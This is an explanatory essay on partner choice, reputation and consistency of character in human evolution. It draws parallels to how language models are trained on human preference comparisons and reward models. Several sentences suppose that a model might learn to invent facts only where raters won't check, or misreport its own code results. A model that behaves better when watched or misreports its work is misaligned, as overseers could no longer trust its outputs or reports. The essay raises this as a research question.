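# Reputation, partner choice and consistent moral character in human evolution and in language models trained on human feedback

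## Partner choice, reputation and training on human feedback: the basic ideas

Partner choice means choosing whom to cooperate with, and leaving or avoiding those who cooperate badly. Biologists study it in fish, baboons and people, and several theories of human evolution give it a large role in explaining why people have morals. According to these theories, cheats lose partners and people without partners do badly, so evolution should have favoured traits that make a person a good partner. A seemingly similar question now arises about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them partly on human judgments of which of two answers is better.

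A woman plans to open a shop with a man, but calls it off when she sees him cheat at cards. He may still keep honest books, and many people treat card games as exempt from the usual rules. But she takes the cheating as a sign of what sort of person he is. Where most people reason this way, a man caught cheating at cards stands to lose much more than the money in the game, because people also avoid him as a partner in other things.

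Suppose a rater compares two answers from a language model to a legal question and marks down the one with an invented court case. Training on that judgment makes answers of that kind less likely. The model may also become more careful with the truth in medicine, or fairer, or kinder. Or it may learn something much narrower, such as not inventing court cases, or inventing them only where a rater won't check. Whether the model is under the same kind of pressure as the card player depends on what that pressure consists of, and cheating can harm the cheater in several quite different ways.

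### Reciprocity, punishment and partner choice

A theory of cooperation has to explain how people who give something up to help others make up the loss. The simplest answer is direct reciprocity. Ada helps Ben bring in his hay because he helped her last month, and if he stays at home this time, she stays at home next time. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one player copies the other's last move, a strategy called tit for tat, the other does worse over many rounds by defecting than by cooperating.

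Punishment also works on a partner who stays. Ben takes more than his share of the hay, and Ada keeps his rake until he makes up for it. The quarrel leaves her worse off now, but she hopes to recover the loss through his better behaviour later. *To Punish or to Leave* (2015) groups the threat of punishment with the promise of reward as "partner control". Punishment is hard to separate from direct reciprocity, since withholding help is itself a mild punishment, and *Selectivity in early prosocial behavior*, an article on how young children direct their help, counts tit for tat as partner control too. In the standard case of partner control, neither party can withdraw or switch partners.

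In indirect reciprocity, someone who helps one person is later helped by another. Ada has never helped Carla, but Carla saw or heard that Ada helped Ben, so she helps Ada. Suppose helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the recipient $b$. If Carla is certain to help, Ada gains overall when $b > c$. If Carla helps only with probability $q$, Ada gains on average when $qb > c$, so if the benefit is three times the cost, $q$ must be greater than one third.

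Modellers usually give each individual a good or bad reputation and a rule for deciding whom to help. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) lists four rules: help everyone, help only those with a good reputation, help only those with a bad one, or help no one. A separate rule updates reputations after each meeting. Under the simplest version, "image scoring", refusing to help anyone, even a known cheat, lowers a person's reputation. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, point out that people then have a reason to help cheats to protect their own reputations, and cooperation can collapse. A "standing" rule avoids this by not counting justified refusals against the people who make them.

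Ada can also leave. If Ben loafs, she can bring in next year's hay with Dan instead of trying to reform Ben. Standard models of repeated games exclude this option because they assume that players' choices don't affect their chance of meeting again. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, note that letting players end a partnership and look for someone else limits how well partners can discipline each other. The option to leave protects Ada from Ben's loafing, but it also lets Ben escape any penalty she planned.

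Ada can decide to leave Ben after working with him, but to choose Dan in advance she needs some idea of what he is like, which his reputation can give her. Roberts and colleagues complain that researchers have used "indirect reciprocity" as an umbrella term for every benefit that reaches a helper through third parties, and they describe reputation-based partner choice as a separate process with two stages. In the first stage, people help where others can see, at a loss to themselves. In the second, they choose partners for a joint venture that benefits both sides, and the most helpful people should tend to end up with each other. Helping in public is worthwhile if people gain more from the better partnership than they lost by helping.

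In indirect reciprocity, Carla gives something up to reward Ada for her kindness to Ben, based on what Ada has already done. When Carla chooses Ada as a partner, she expects to benefit herself, so she uses Ada's past to predict how able and willing Ada will be to help. She also compares candidates, so partner choice can push people to outdo one another in helpfulness. Roberts and colleagues do not expect this escalation from indirect reciprocity.

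### Reputation and social selection

An individual's reputation is what others believe about it from its observed or reported past behaviour. Roberts and colleagues restrict the word to cases with third-party observation or gossip, so what Ada knows of Ben from working beside him would not count. Partner choice can happen without reputation in either sense. Female baboons, for instance, trade grooming for access to another female's infant, and the choice of partner can be based on the offer alone.

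The card player's trouble comes from having a pooled reputation, one that reflects his conduct in every kind of situation. If he had separate reputations for cards and business, he would lose his seat at the card table but keep his shop.

Manrique, Zeidler and colleagues (2021), in *The psychological foundations of reputation-based cooperation*, separate the ability to evaluate other people's reputations from the ability to manage one's own, and argue that the two probably rest on different mental capacities. People who manage their reputations well are harder to evaluate, because they can be generous in company but mean or dishonest when they think nobody can see.

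Partner choice happens within a lifetime, but over generations it may lead to social selection, which is natural selection that works through other individuals' choices of social partners, much as one form of sexual selection works through choices of mates. (Some biologists use "social selection" more broadly, for any difference in reproduction that comes from social competition.) Partner choice can lead to social selection only if being chosen affects how many descendants a person leaves and the traits that choosers look for are at least partly heritable.

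Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) defend a theory of this type in *A mutualistic approach to morality*. They argue that morality is an adaptation to competition to be chosen for mutually beneficial cooperation. Such competition might favour real virtue or only a convincing show of it. In *Moral Reputation* (2012), Sperber and Baumard suggest that acting on genuine moral motives may be the best way to earn a good reputation, but that a separate concern for reputation has probably evolved as well.

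### Three meanings of "consistent character"

A forecast about a partner can rest on quite different regularities, and people call all of them consistency of character.

Stability over time means that a person behaves the same way when the same kind of situation recurs, so a man who cheats at cards now will still cheat at cards in ten years. Cross-situational consistency means that a person shows the same trait in different situations, including unobserved ones, so the card cheat also pads his expenses and keeps a wallet he finds on an empty road. Unity of character means that different virtues go together, so an honest person is more likely than a dishonest one to be kind and fair.

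None of these implies another. A man who cheats at cards every week for thirty years but never in business is stable, but his honesty depends on the setting. A tax inspector may be honest in every part of her life and also cold and grudging throughout it, so being consistent in one virtue doesn't mean having the others. A drinker may be honest, kind and fair when sober and none of these when drunk, so his virtues occur together but are not very stable.

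Researchers therefore have to measure stability, cross-situational consistency and unity separately. They measure stability by giving the same test twice, consistency by giving different tests of one trait, such as honesty with money and honesty about mistakes, and unity by checking whether people who score high on honesty also score high on kindness. A strong correlation on one of these measures does not establish the others. Likewise, a language model that answers the same question truthfully on Monday and on Friday has shown stability, but it may still misreport the results of its own code, or it may be truthful in every situation but unfair.

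The woman who called off the shop because she expected the man to keep dishonest accounts was relying on cross-situational consistency. If she also expected him to bully the staff, she was relying on unity. It is not obvious how much of this the theory of partner choice needs. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their two-stage account assumes a link between past and future help, and give three possible reasons for it: physical ability may last, one person's stake in another's welfare may last, or changing one's behaviour to suit the occasion may have drawbacks. The first two are mainly reasons to expect stability over time. The third could perhaps also explain consistency across situations, but none of them explains why an honest person should also be kind.

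### How training on human feedback works

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a great many adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, in the voice of a good person or a dishonest one. Developers then train it more briefly on example requests and replies, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it.

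Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences to train models, because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these preferences a proxy signal, and traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible. It helps that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject.

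A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks one, though the details vary. In Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to prefer one response. An early version of the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena allowed ties, and some products collect only a thumbs up or down. Developers who collect comparisons mostly reduce each one to a chosen response and a rejected one, and these records are the preference data. Raters also follow written instructions, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI released the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and they contain pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

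A pile of comparisons is not yet something to train a chatbot against. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that two responses to the same prompt, A and B, have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

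The probability is one half when the scores are equal, about 73% with a lead of one point, and about 95% with a lead of three. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

The scores come from a reward model, typically a language model adapted to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts its weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The lower the probability the reward model gave a choice, the more that choice changes the weights, with almost no change for choices it already predicted confidently.

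In the last stage, the chatbot generates responses to a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it was at the start of this stage.

That one score has to reflect everything the raters responded to. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface. The rater who marked down the invented court case may well have thought the model dishonest, but the comparison records only that the rater preferred the other answer.

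A language model can take the human rater's place and compare the responses by following a written list of principles. Anthropic described one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the feedback used to train a current chatbot comes from people and how much from other models. Lambert lists the balance between human and AI feedback among the field's open questions, and describes the collection of preference data as the most opaque part of the process.

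### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models of partner choice can show which traits choosy partners would favour under stated assumptions, but not whether the lives of human ancestors met those assumptions. Experiments can show whether people who learn that someone cheated in one setting withdraw trust from that person in another. They can't show that withdrawing trust is wise. That requires measuring the same people repeatedly in different situations, preferably including some where they think nobody is looking. Field studies of friendship and food sharing come closer to testing the evolutionary claim because they can show whether people with good reputations get better partners, though connecting this to natural selection would also require data on survival and reproduction.

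For language models, records of raters' choices can show which qualities win comparisons. They can also help show whether raters credit honesty and kindness separately or let an overall impression colour both, which psychologists call a halo effect. Only a training experiment can settle what a model learns from those choices. In such an experiment, researchers train copies of one model on different data and then test them on traits the data did not cover. Tests of released models measure the systems people use, but pretraining, human comparisons, AI feedback and other factors have all shaped those systems, so finding that a model is consistent does not show which of these made it so.

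## Why choosy partners might favour real virtue: the evolutionary arguments

The man who cheated at cards lost his shop because the woman happened to see him. If he had waited until nobody could see, he would have kept both his winnings and the shop. So partner choice might favour careful cheats as much as honest people. Several writers have nevertheless argued that choosers do better with partners who are good even when nobody is looking, and that people therefore benefit from being that kind of partner.

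### Why a partner's motives matter

The biologist Robert Trivers gave an early version of the argument in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). He mainly proposed that natural selection could have given people impulses to help even strangers, if helpers tend to be helped in return. Scientific American's *Darwinian Giant Robert Trivers Riffs on Toddler Tantrums* gives the example of a man who jumps into a pond to save someone from drowning. People who never return a favour soon run out of helpers. Trivers saw a harder problem in subtle cheats, who return favours but always give a little less than they got.

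Suppose Ben takes too much of the hay and afterwards brings Ada a sack of apples. He may feel guilty, or he may have calculated that she will otherwise find another helper. She gets the same apples either way, but his motive affects what she can expect of him next year. If he was calculating, he will cheat when she is unlikely to find out or is too ill to be of further use to him. If he felt guilty, he will probably feel guilty again. Trivers concludes that selection may favour distrust of people whose help isn't motivated by generosity or guilt, because their help is less reliable.

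If people choose partners in this way, those who really have the feelings should gain from it, provided others can tell a real feeling from an imitation. Trivers did not assume they could. He expected selection to favour sham guilt, sham sympathy and sham gratitude as well, and then better ways of spotting them. His argument would explain some stability over time and honesty towards a partner who isn't watching, but not why Ben would be honest with the tax collector.

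The economist Robert Frank made it much clearer how a real feeling could benefit the person who has it. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) studies situations in which people would do better if they could commit themselves to conduct that they will later want to abandon. His book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) calls this the commitment problem. In one example, a good cook and a good manager could run a profitable restaurant together, but the cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could falsify the accounts, and neither could catch the other. If both care only about money, both will cheat, and if they foresee this, they may never open the restaurant, although running it honestly would have left them both better off.

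A promise doesn't help much, because keeping it will cost money. A conscience would help if it made even safe cheating unattractive and if the other partner could tell it was there. Frank's 1987 example of a visible sign of conscience is a blush. It may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person known to blush when lying has an advantage wherever people need someone they can trust.

Guilt is only one of the emotions that could work like this. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, pairs it with anger, which drives people to punish a cheat even when they lose more by punishing than they could recover. A neighbour who knows Ada's temper will hesitate before he takes her rake. Her temper may deter him even if neither of them can move away, so part of Frank's argument doesn't depend on partner choice. The restaurant example does, because the cook can decide to open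 it with this manager, with someone else or not at all.

The claim that people can do better for themselves by not calculating what is best for them seems paradoxical, as a review of the book in The New York Review of Books remarked. The reviewer imagines refusing a cheap South African melon under apartheid, even after hearing an apparently convincing argument that the boycott won't help. The paradox goes away if one separates the disposition from the individual act. Each honest act costs the manager whatever he could have stolen that day, but without the disposition he would have no restaurant to manage. Refusing the melon, however, brings no such gain unless somebody who is looking for a principled partner hears about it.

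So Frank's argument depends on other people being able to detect the conscience. If a thief could easily look just as sincere, he would get the restaurant and the money too. Frank replies that people find it hard to produce or suppress a blush, or some facial movements, at will. He also asks readers to imagine losing an envelope with their name on it and a thousand dollars inside, and to think of someone outside their family who would certainly return it. Frank expects that most can, though they have probably never seen that person in that situation. This suggests that people believe they can recognise honesty, but they may be wrong. Experimenters have since tested whether people can pick out defectors.

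Frank has another reply, which does not depend on visible signs of emotion such as blushing. He argues that a long clean record is fairly good evidence of a conscience, because most people without a conscience would have slipped. A careful cheat could have a good reputation too, but the gain from cheating usually comes at once and the loss later, and people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone who is honest only out of prudence will therefore sometimes cheat when it is against his interests, and get caught. Guilt also hurts immediately, so it can outweigh the temptation. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes moral sentiments, on Frank's account, as settling a conflict between short-term expediency and long-term prudence in favour of prudence.

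This would explain why people who are honest when watched are also honest when unwatched, which is the kind of consistency that matters most to a business partner. It doesn't explain how many kinds of situation the guilt has to cover. A manager who would never tamper with the accounts but cheats at cards without guilt is good enough for the restaurant. His cheating harms him only if the cook takes it as evidence of how he would handle the accounts.

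### How far competition for partners could push virtue

In the restaurant example, people need only enough guilt to keep the accounts honest. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who works on evolution, has proposed that competition for partners could push moral traits well beyond this minimum. He takes the idea from the biologist Ronald Fisher's theory of sexual selection. If peahens prefer long tails, their chicks tend to inherit genes for long tails from the father and genes for the preference from the mother. The two kinds of gene become correlated, so when long-tailed males have more offspring, the preference spreads along with the tail. Tails can then grow until they seriously hamper the birds.

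Nesse (2007), in *Runaway Social Selection for Displays of Partner Value and Altruism*, starts from the premise that people prefer partners who have valuable resources and give them selectively to close partners. Individuals who display these qualities can choose among many partners, and the choosy ones select partners who also have a lot to offer. Displays and preferences therefore become correlated, and people with both do well. As others become choosier, people benefit from displaying more. Nesse concludes that this process could have shaped altruism, empathy, moral capacities and the ability to work out what other people think. By the end of the process, these traits would still bring a net benefit, but they might shorten lives, use up resources or make people more vulnerable to mental disorders.

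People who hunt or trade together do not usually have children together, so social partners lack the simple mechanism by which a chick inherits both its father's tail and its mother's preference for it. Nesse relies instead on a correlation between the traits people show and the preferences they act on. Without equations, it is hard to judge whether this correlation is enough to make the process reinforce itself.

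If it is, Nesse's argument could explain why some people make great sacrifices for others. It explains consistency less well. His ideal partner gives selectively, so the argument supports loyalty to friends better than honesty towards everyone. And even if humans evolved all the virtues, the same people wouldn't necessarily have all of them. For example, humans evolved both good eyesight and long legs, but people with sharp eyes don't have especially long legs.

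The psychologist Geoffrey Miller comes closer to an argument for unity in *Sexual Selection for Moral Virtues* (2007), where the partner is a mate and both sexes choose. Miller observes that people find kindness, fidelity, magnanimity and heroism attractive, and argues that these virtues help show whether a possible mate has good genes, would be a good parent or would treat a partner well. If the virtues are partly heritable, and difficult for people of lower quality to keep up, then choosing mates for them could have made them more common or more pronounced.

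The good-genes part of Miller's argument suggests why virtues might occur together. If harmful mutations interfere with brain development, and kindness and courage both depend on it, people with fewer such mutations should tend to be both kinder and braver. But the correlation might be very weak, and the rest of Miller's argument doesn't require one. A brave man may be a poor father, so a woman choosing a mate has reason to check each quality separately. People also have unusually strong reasons to pretend during courtship, although a pretence becomes harder to keep up as time passes.

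Baumard, André and Sperber also base their theory on competition to be chosen as a partner, but they expect it to produce much less generosity than Nesse does. In their account, partners pass over people who offer less than others do and exploit people who offer more, so the best policy is to share the costs and benefits of cooperation impartially. The disagreement is about what an unusually generous person gets in return. If extra generosity attracts better partners, as Nesse supposes, the generous person may gain more than they give up. If it mostly attracts people who take the extra without returning it, selection will not favour giving more than a fair share.

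### A selfish function and a sincere motive

Baumard, André and Sperber distinguish a trait's evolutionary function, which explains why it spread, from the motives of people who have it. They use this distinction to answer the suspicion that all these theories reduce virtue to disguised selfishness. Hunger spread because eating keeps animals alive, but people can eat because they are hungry, without aiming to survive. Similarly, a person may simply want to be fair, although that desire spread because fair people found more partners. Showing that moral conduct earns a good reputation therefore doesn't establish that people act morally in order to gain one.

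This shows that sincere motives are possible, but selection could equally have produced people who wanted only a good name. In *Moral Reputation*, Sperber and Baumard give a reason to expect sincere motives. People form opinions of each other from many sources, including gossip and guesses about motives, and nobody can keep track of them all. Working out each time whether cheating is safe takes effort, and a mistake can badly damage a person's reputation. Someone who just wants to be fair avoids both the effort and the risk. Sperber and Baumard therefore think genuine moral motives may earn people the best reputation.

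Someone who sincerely wants to be fair could be fair in the shop, with the hay and at the card table, whether or not anyone is watching, so this argument supports cross-situational consistency better than Trivers's or Nesse's. But it mostly supports consistency in fairness, and someone could split every profit exactly and still be cold to a partner who was ill.

### The case for a convincing show

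An opponent can accept most of this and still conclude that partner choice favours the appearance of virtue over real virtue. Choosers can respond only to what they see, hear or infer. If two people look equally good, they get equally good partners, and the one who also takes what he can in private ends up with more. Selection should then favour people who behave worse in private than in public wherever the difference is easy to hide. Since an ordinary liar may give himself away, the most successful cheat would be someone who believes he is good, behaves well in company and finds respectable reasons for favouring himself when he is alone.

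The psychologist Daniel Batson has some evidence that people do something like this. He uses the term moral hypocrisy for the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. In experiments in the late 1990s, he and his colleagues let participants assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger, who would believe that chance had decided. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The experimenters supplied a coin and suggested that flipping it was the fairest way to choose. About half the participants flipped it, and roughly nine in ten of these gave themselves the better task, although a fair coin would have given it to only about half of them.

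These participants chose a fair procedure and then ignored or reinterpreted the result. The stakes were tiny, though, and they would never deal with the stranger again, so they may have behaved worse than they would towards a partner they wanted to keep. In a later version, participants who flipped the coin in front of a mirror gave themselves the better task only about half the time. Fairness seems to have mattered to them, but they could avoid applying it if nothing drew attention to the gap between that standard and their behaviour.

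Trivers later helped to explain how such a gap could be useful. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), he and William von Hippel argue that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who believes his own story doesn't have to keep the truth and the lie apart, hide his nervousness or remember what he said to whom, as a conscious liar does. If the truth comes out, others may also punish him less, because he seems to have made an honest mistake. Self-deception is a difficulty for Frank's argument, since a blush comes from knowing that one is lying, and the self-deceiver doesn't know it.

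Robert Kurzban takes the idea further in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). He argues that the mind consists of many specialised systems that evolved to solve different problems and need not share information. The system that explains a person's conduct to others is something like a press secretary, who can defend the government more convincingly if he hasn't been told everything. Someone may therefore sincerely condemn in other people what he does himself, without noticing the contradiction. On this view, we should expect people to be consistent mainly where others can check, and inconsistent elsewhere.

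### When faking costs more than it brings in

Defenders of real virtue usually reply that faking is costly and risks exposure. Let $g$ be what a person gains by cheating on some occasion, $p$ the chance that others find out, and $L$ what she then loses in future partnerships. On average, cheating pays only when

$$g > pL$$

Suppose she could take £10 from the till, and exposure would cost her £2,000. She gains on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in two hundred. If she thinks the chance is one in a thousand but it is really one in a hundred, she takes the £10 and loses an average of £20 through exposure.

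But this doesn't yet favour honest people, because a cheat who always judged $p$ correctly would cheat only when it benefited them, and would do better than someone who never cheated. Honesty does better only if the harm from the cheat's mistakes, together with the effort of judging each occasion, outweighs the gains from safe cheating. That is most likely where exposure is damaging and hard to predict, as in a small group with long partnerships, a lot of gossip and nowhere for a disgraced person to start again. Pooled reputation also helps, because it makes $L$ larger. Better partners must be available too, because a cheat has little to fear from being found out if everyone cheats a little.

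The reply fails in other conditions. People lose less by exposure if they deal mostly with strangers, can easily move on, or have enough power that others have to put up with them. And even the risk of a very damaging exposure may not deter someone who faces a single huge temptation.

A more troublesome objection is that someone could follow a rough rule instead of calculating every time or being honest every time. They might, for example, be honest except with a stranger's money far from home. Such a rule takes almost no thought and seldom leads to exposure. The effort and risk of faking might therefore favour people who are dishonest only where there is plainly no real chance of discovery. They would favour people who are honest everywhere only if such exceptions are hard to contain, perhaps because small dishonesties become habits or because other people can sense the exceptions.

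Self-deception is a bigger problem for Frank's version of the reply, which relies on facial expressions, than for Sperber and Baumard's, which relies on conduct coming to light in ways that people can't control. It removes the nervousness and much of the mental effort of deceiving others, so it seriously weakens any argument that relies on signs such as blushing. But if a manager takes £10 from the till in the sincere belief that the restaurant owed it to him, a cook who counts the cash may still find it missing and leave. The manager may even take fewer precautions than a conscious thief, because he doesn't think he has anything to hide.

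Verbal arguments can show that a sincere motive is compatible with a selfish function, and they can identify the conditions that matter. But it is hard to work out in words how much honesty would result, because those conditions change with the population. Checking a partner's character takes time, for example, and it is worth doing while cheats are common. If nearly everyone becomes honest, people have little reason to check, so cheats do well again and checking becomes worthwhile again. Such a population might settle at a mixture of honest people and cheats, or keep swinging between having few cheats and having many. It is also unclear how honesty would get started, since the first few people with a conscience gain little from it if nobody has yet learned to recognise one. In 1987, Frank turned to a model in which people's tastes are a result of the analysis instead of an assumption.

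## What the mathematical models show about consistency

Frank's argument needs a visible sign of conscience, such as a blush. A later model relies on whether a person works out how demanding a favour will be before agreeing to do it, which may be easier to see. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) begins with a colleague who asks how long a paper is before he will proofread it. People trust him less than a colleague who agrees at once, even if both do the proofreading. Trivers had already explained in words why people might distrust a calculating helper. Hoffman and colleagues turn his reasoning into a game to work out when the distrust makes sense and when a person gains by not calculating.

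### Cooperating without looking

Ben and Ada can be the two players in this "envelope game". In each round Ben receives an envelope containing a note of the temptation, which is how much he would gain by letting Ada down this time. The temptation is low with probability $p$ and high with probability $1-p$. Ben chooses whether to open the envelope, and then he cooperates or defects. Ada sees whether he looked and what he did, and then ends or continues the relationship. If she continues it, there is another round with probability $w$.

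If Ben cooperates, he gets $a$ and Ada gets $b$. If he defects, he gets $c_l$ when the temptation is low and $c_h$ when it is high, and Ada gets $d$, which is negative. Both temptations are larger than $a$, so in any single round Ben does better by defecting. Low temptations are more common than high ones. The model also assumes that

$$pb + (1-p)d < 0$$

so Ada loses on average from a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

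A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. One equilibrium always exists, in which Ben always defects and Ada always leaves. Whether a cooperative pair is also an equilibrium depends on how much a lasting relationship is worth to Ben. If he always cooperates and Ada stays, he gets $a$ now, $a$ again with probability $w$, and so on, for an expected total of $a/(1-w)$.

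Suppose Ada leaves anyone who looks. If Ben opens the envelope, this round will be his last, so he may as well defect whatever the note says. On average he then gets the average of the two temptations, and he does at least as well by not looking if

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \ge p\,c_l + (1-p)\,c_h$$

Suppose instead that Ada doesn't mind looking and leaves only if he defects. Ben will then sometimes know that the temptation is high. He will go on cooperating only if the relationship is worth at least as much to him as the high temptation:

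$$\frac{a}{1-w} \ge c_h$$

The second condition is harder to meet. Take some made-up numbers: $a=1$, $b=1$, $w=0.8$, $p=0.8$, $c_l=2$, $c_h=12$ and $d=-5$. The relationship is worth 5 to Ben. The average temptation is 4, so he does better by not looking, but the high temptation is 12, so he would take it if he saw it. These are his average total payoffs:

| Ben's strategy | Ada leaves if he looks | Ada leaves only if he defects |
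|---|---|---|
| Never look, always cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Look, always cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| Look, cooperate only when the temptation is low | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Always defect | 4 | 4 |

If Ada leaves only after a defection, Ben's best plan is to look, cooperate while the temptation is low, and take the 12 when it comes. Ada loses about 0.56 on average from such a relationship. She can't rely on a Ben who looks, because his good behaviour so far may only mean that the 12 hasn't come yet. A Ben who doesn't look will let the 12 go by, even though he would get more from taking it than from the rest of the relationship. In this game, he gains from this commitment because Ada would otherwise leave.

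Ben's looking does Ada no harm in itself, so it may seem odd that she leaves because of it. If he never looks, she does equally well whether or not she watches for it, and she might stop watching. Hoffman and colleagues reply that even a small chance of his looking makes watching worthwhile. They also simulated populations in which strategies with higher payoffs became more common, as they would through reproduction or imitation. From some starting points, players in Ben's position all ended up cooperating without looking, while players in Ada's position became a mixture of those who left lookers and those who left only defectors. With the payoffs in the table, those who left lookers would have to make up at least about 68% of the Adas, since otherwise Ben would do better to look and wait for the 12.

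Ada has less reason to care about her partner's motives when a defection would hurt her less. If she lost 3 from a defection instead of 5, she would still gain 0.2 a round from a partner who gave in only to high temptations, so she would do better to keep him. She also needn't care if the high temptation is smaller than the value of the relationship, as it may be for a business partner who could make a little money by cutting her out of one deal. In the model, people therefore have a reason to prefer uncalculating partners mainly where large temptations are rare and giving in to them does a lot of damage.

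The model's weakness is that it requires Ada to see whether Ben looked. If he could peek unnoticed, he would get the 8.9. Hoffman and colleagues think their assumption is more realistic than Frank's, because people who are weighing the downsides often reveal it by asking questions or taking time to answer. But Ben could weigh them beforehand, in private, and then agree without hesitation.

In a variant of the game, the envelope also contains the chance that the relationship will continue. In this version, a player who doesn't look cooperates even in what turns out to be the last round. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people may have learned or evolved not to consider who is watching, so that others can count on them when nobody is watching. Of the models' results, this comes closest to explaining why people are honest in private, but it requires that others can tell whether a person is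 checking for witnesses.

They also apply the model to politicians. They argue that if a politician supports gay marriage only once it has become popular, women's rights activists will distrust him too, even if he has always supported their cause. This may well be true, but the game contains only one kind of favour, so it can't show that a person who calculates about one issue is likely to calculate about another.

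### Rules that allow no excuses

A partner who never considers the cost will sometimes help when he shouldn't. If Ben is seriously ill, Ada would usually rather bring in the hay without him. But if she accepts illness as an excuse, he can say he is ill when he is only lazy. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to compare a flexible norm, which allows such excuses, with a rigid one, which does not.

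The people who build reputations in this model differ in patience. Each has a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which is what a benefit of 1 in the next round is worth to that person now. They first decide whether to contribute to a common project. Contributors normally give up $\gamma$, but with probability $p$ a person faces hardship and would have to give up $\gamma_H$, which is more than the contribution is worth to everybody else. Others see who contributed, but they can't be sure why someone did not. A person in hardship who doesn't contribute appears to have a good excuse, while a shirker appears to have one with probability $\varepsilon$, which measures plausible deniability.

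Afterwards each person meets a series of choosers. A chooser who trusts someone gives up $c$ so that the person gains $b$ (the letters have new meanings here). The person can then return the favour, giving up $c$ so that the chooser gains $b$, or cheat and give nothing. The first chooser trusts contributors under both norms, and under the flexible norm she also trusts people who seem to have a good excuse for not contributing. Later choosers trust people who returned the favour last time and refuse those who cheated.

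Lie-Panis and colleagues illustrate the model with $c=1$, $b=2$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\gamma_H=2$ and $p=0.2$, and vary $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.5. Take $\varepsilon=0.3$. Under the rigid norm, a shirker is certain to lose the next chooser's trust, which is worth $\delta b$ to him now. He contributes if this is at least $\gamma$, so the threshold is

$$\delta \ge \frac{\gamma}{b} = 0.25$$

Under the flexible norm he loses that trust only if his excuse fails, so he needs more patience to contribute:

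$$\delta \ge \frac{\gamma}{(1-\varepsilon)b} \approx 0.357$$

For a person with a discount factor of 0.3, the next chooser's trust is worth 0.6. Under the rigid norm, excuses don't count, so he can get that trust only by contributing. He contributes because he gives up only 0.5 to do so. Under the flexible norm, he would get the trust 30% of the time without contributing. Contributing therefore gains him only 0.42 on average, less than the 0.5 he would give up, so he shirks.

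But it doesn't make him trustworthy. When a chooser trusts him, returning the favour lowers his payoff by 1 and secures further trust worth only 0.6. His patience is below the threshold for returning favours, $c/b = 0.5$, so he cheats. He contributed to the common project to get the chance to cheat. Contributions are useful evidence of trustworthiness only if enough of the contributors are more patient than he is.

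Under the rigid norm, some people also contribute in hardship. A person who will return favours can expect $b-c$ in every later round, and this is worth paying $\gamma_H$ for if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\gamma_H}{\gamma_H + b - c} \approx 0.667$$

A norm can last only if choosers have good reason to follow it. They pay 1 for the chance of getting 2 back, so they should trust a group only if at least half its members will return the favour. Write $\delta_R$ for the threshold for returning favours, $\delta_F$ for contributing under the flexible norm, and $\delta_N$ and $\delta_H$ for contributing under the rigid norm in normal times and in hardship. $P$ is the share of people whose patience lies in the given range. The flexible norm can exist if, and only if,

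$$\frac{p\,P(\delta \ge \delta_R)}{p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon\,P(\delta < \delta_F)} \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

The left side is the share of trustworthy people among those who seem to have a good excuse. The rigid norm has two conditions. Enough of the contributors must be trustworthy:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,P(\delta \ge \delta_R) + p\,P(\delta \ge \delta_H)}{(1-p)\,P(\delta \ge \delta_N) + p\,P(\delta \ge \delta_H)} \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

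And few enough of those with apparent excuses must be trustworthy, or choosers would do better to trust them after all:

$$\frac{p\,P(\delta_R \le \delta < \delta_H)}{p\,P(\delta < \delta_H) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon\,P(\delta < \delta_N)} < \frac{c}{b}$$

The conditions are easier to follow in an example with a thousand people. Lie-Panis and colleagues use a bell-shaped distribution of patience, but spreading patience evenly between 0 and 1 makes the arithmetic simpler. Two hundred people face hardship. Under the flexible norm, none of them contribute, and another 86 people successfully pretend to be in hardship. Only 100 of these 286 people (35%) would return a favour, so choosers should stop trusting them and the flexible norm collapses. The rigid norm works in this population because 467 of the 667 people who contribute (70%) return favours, while only 17% of the roughly 193 who seem to have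 a good excuse are trustworthy.

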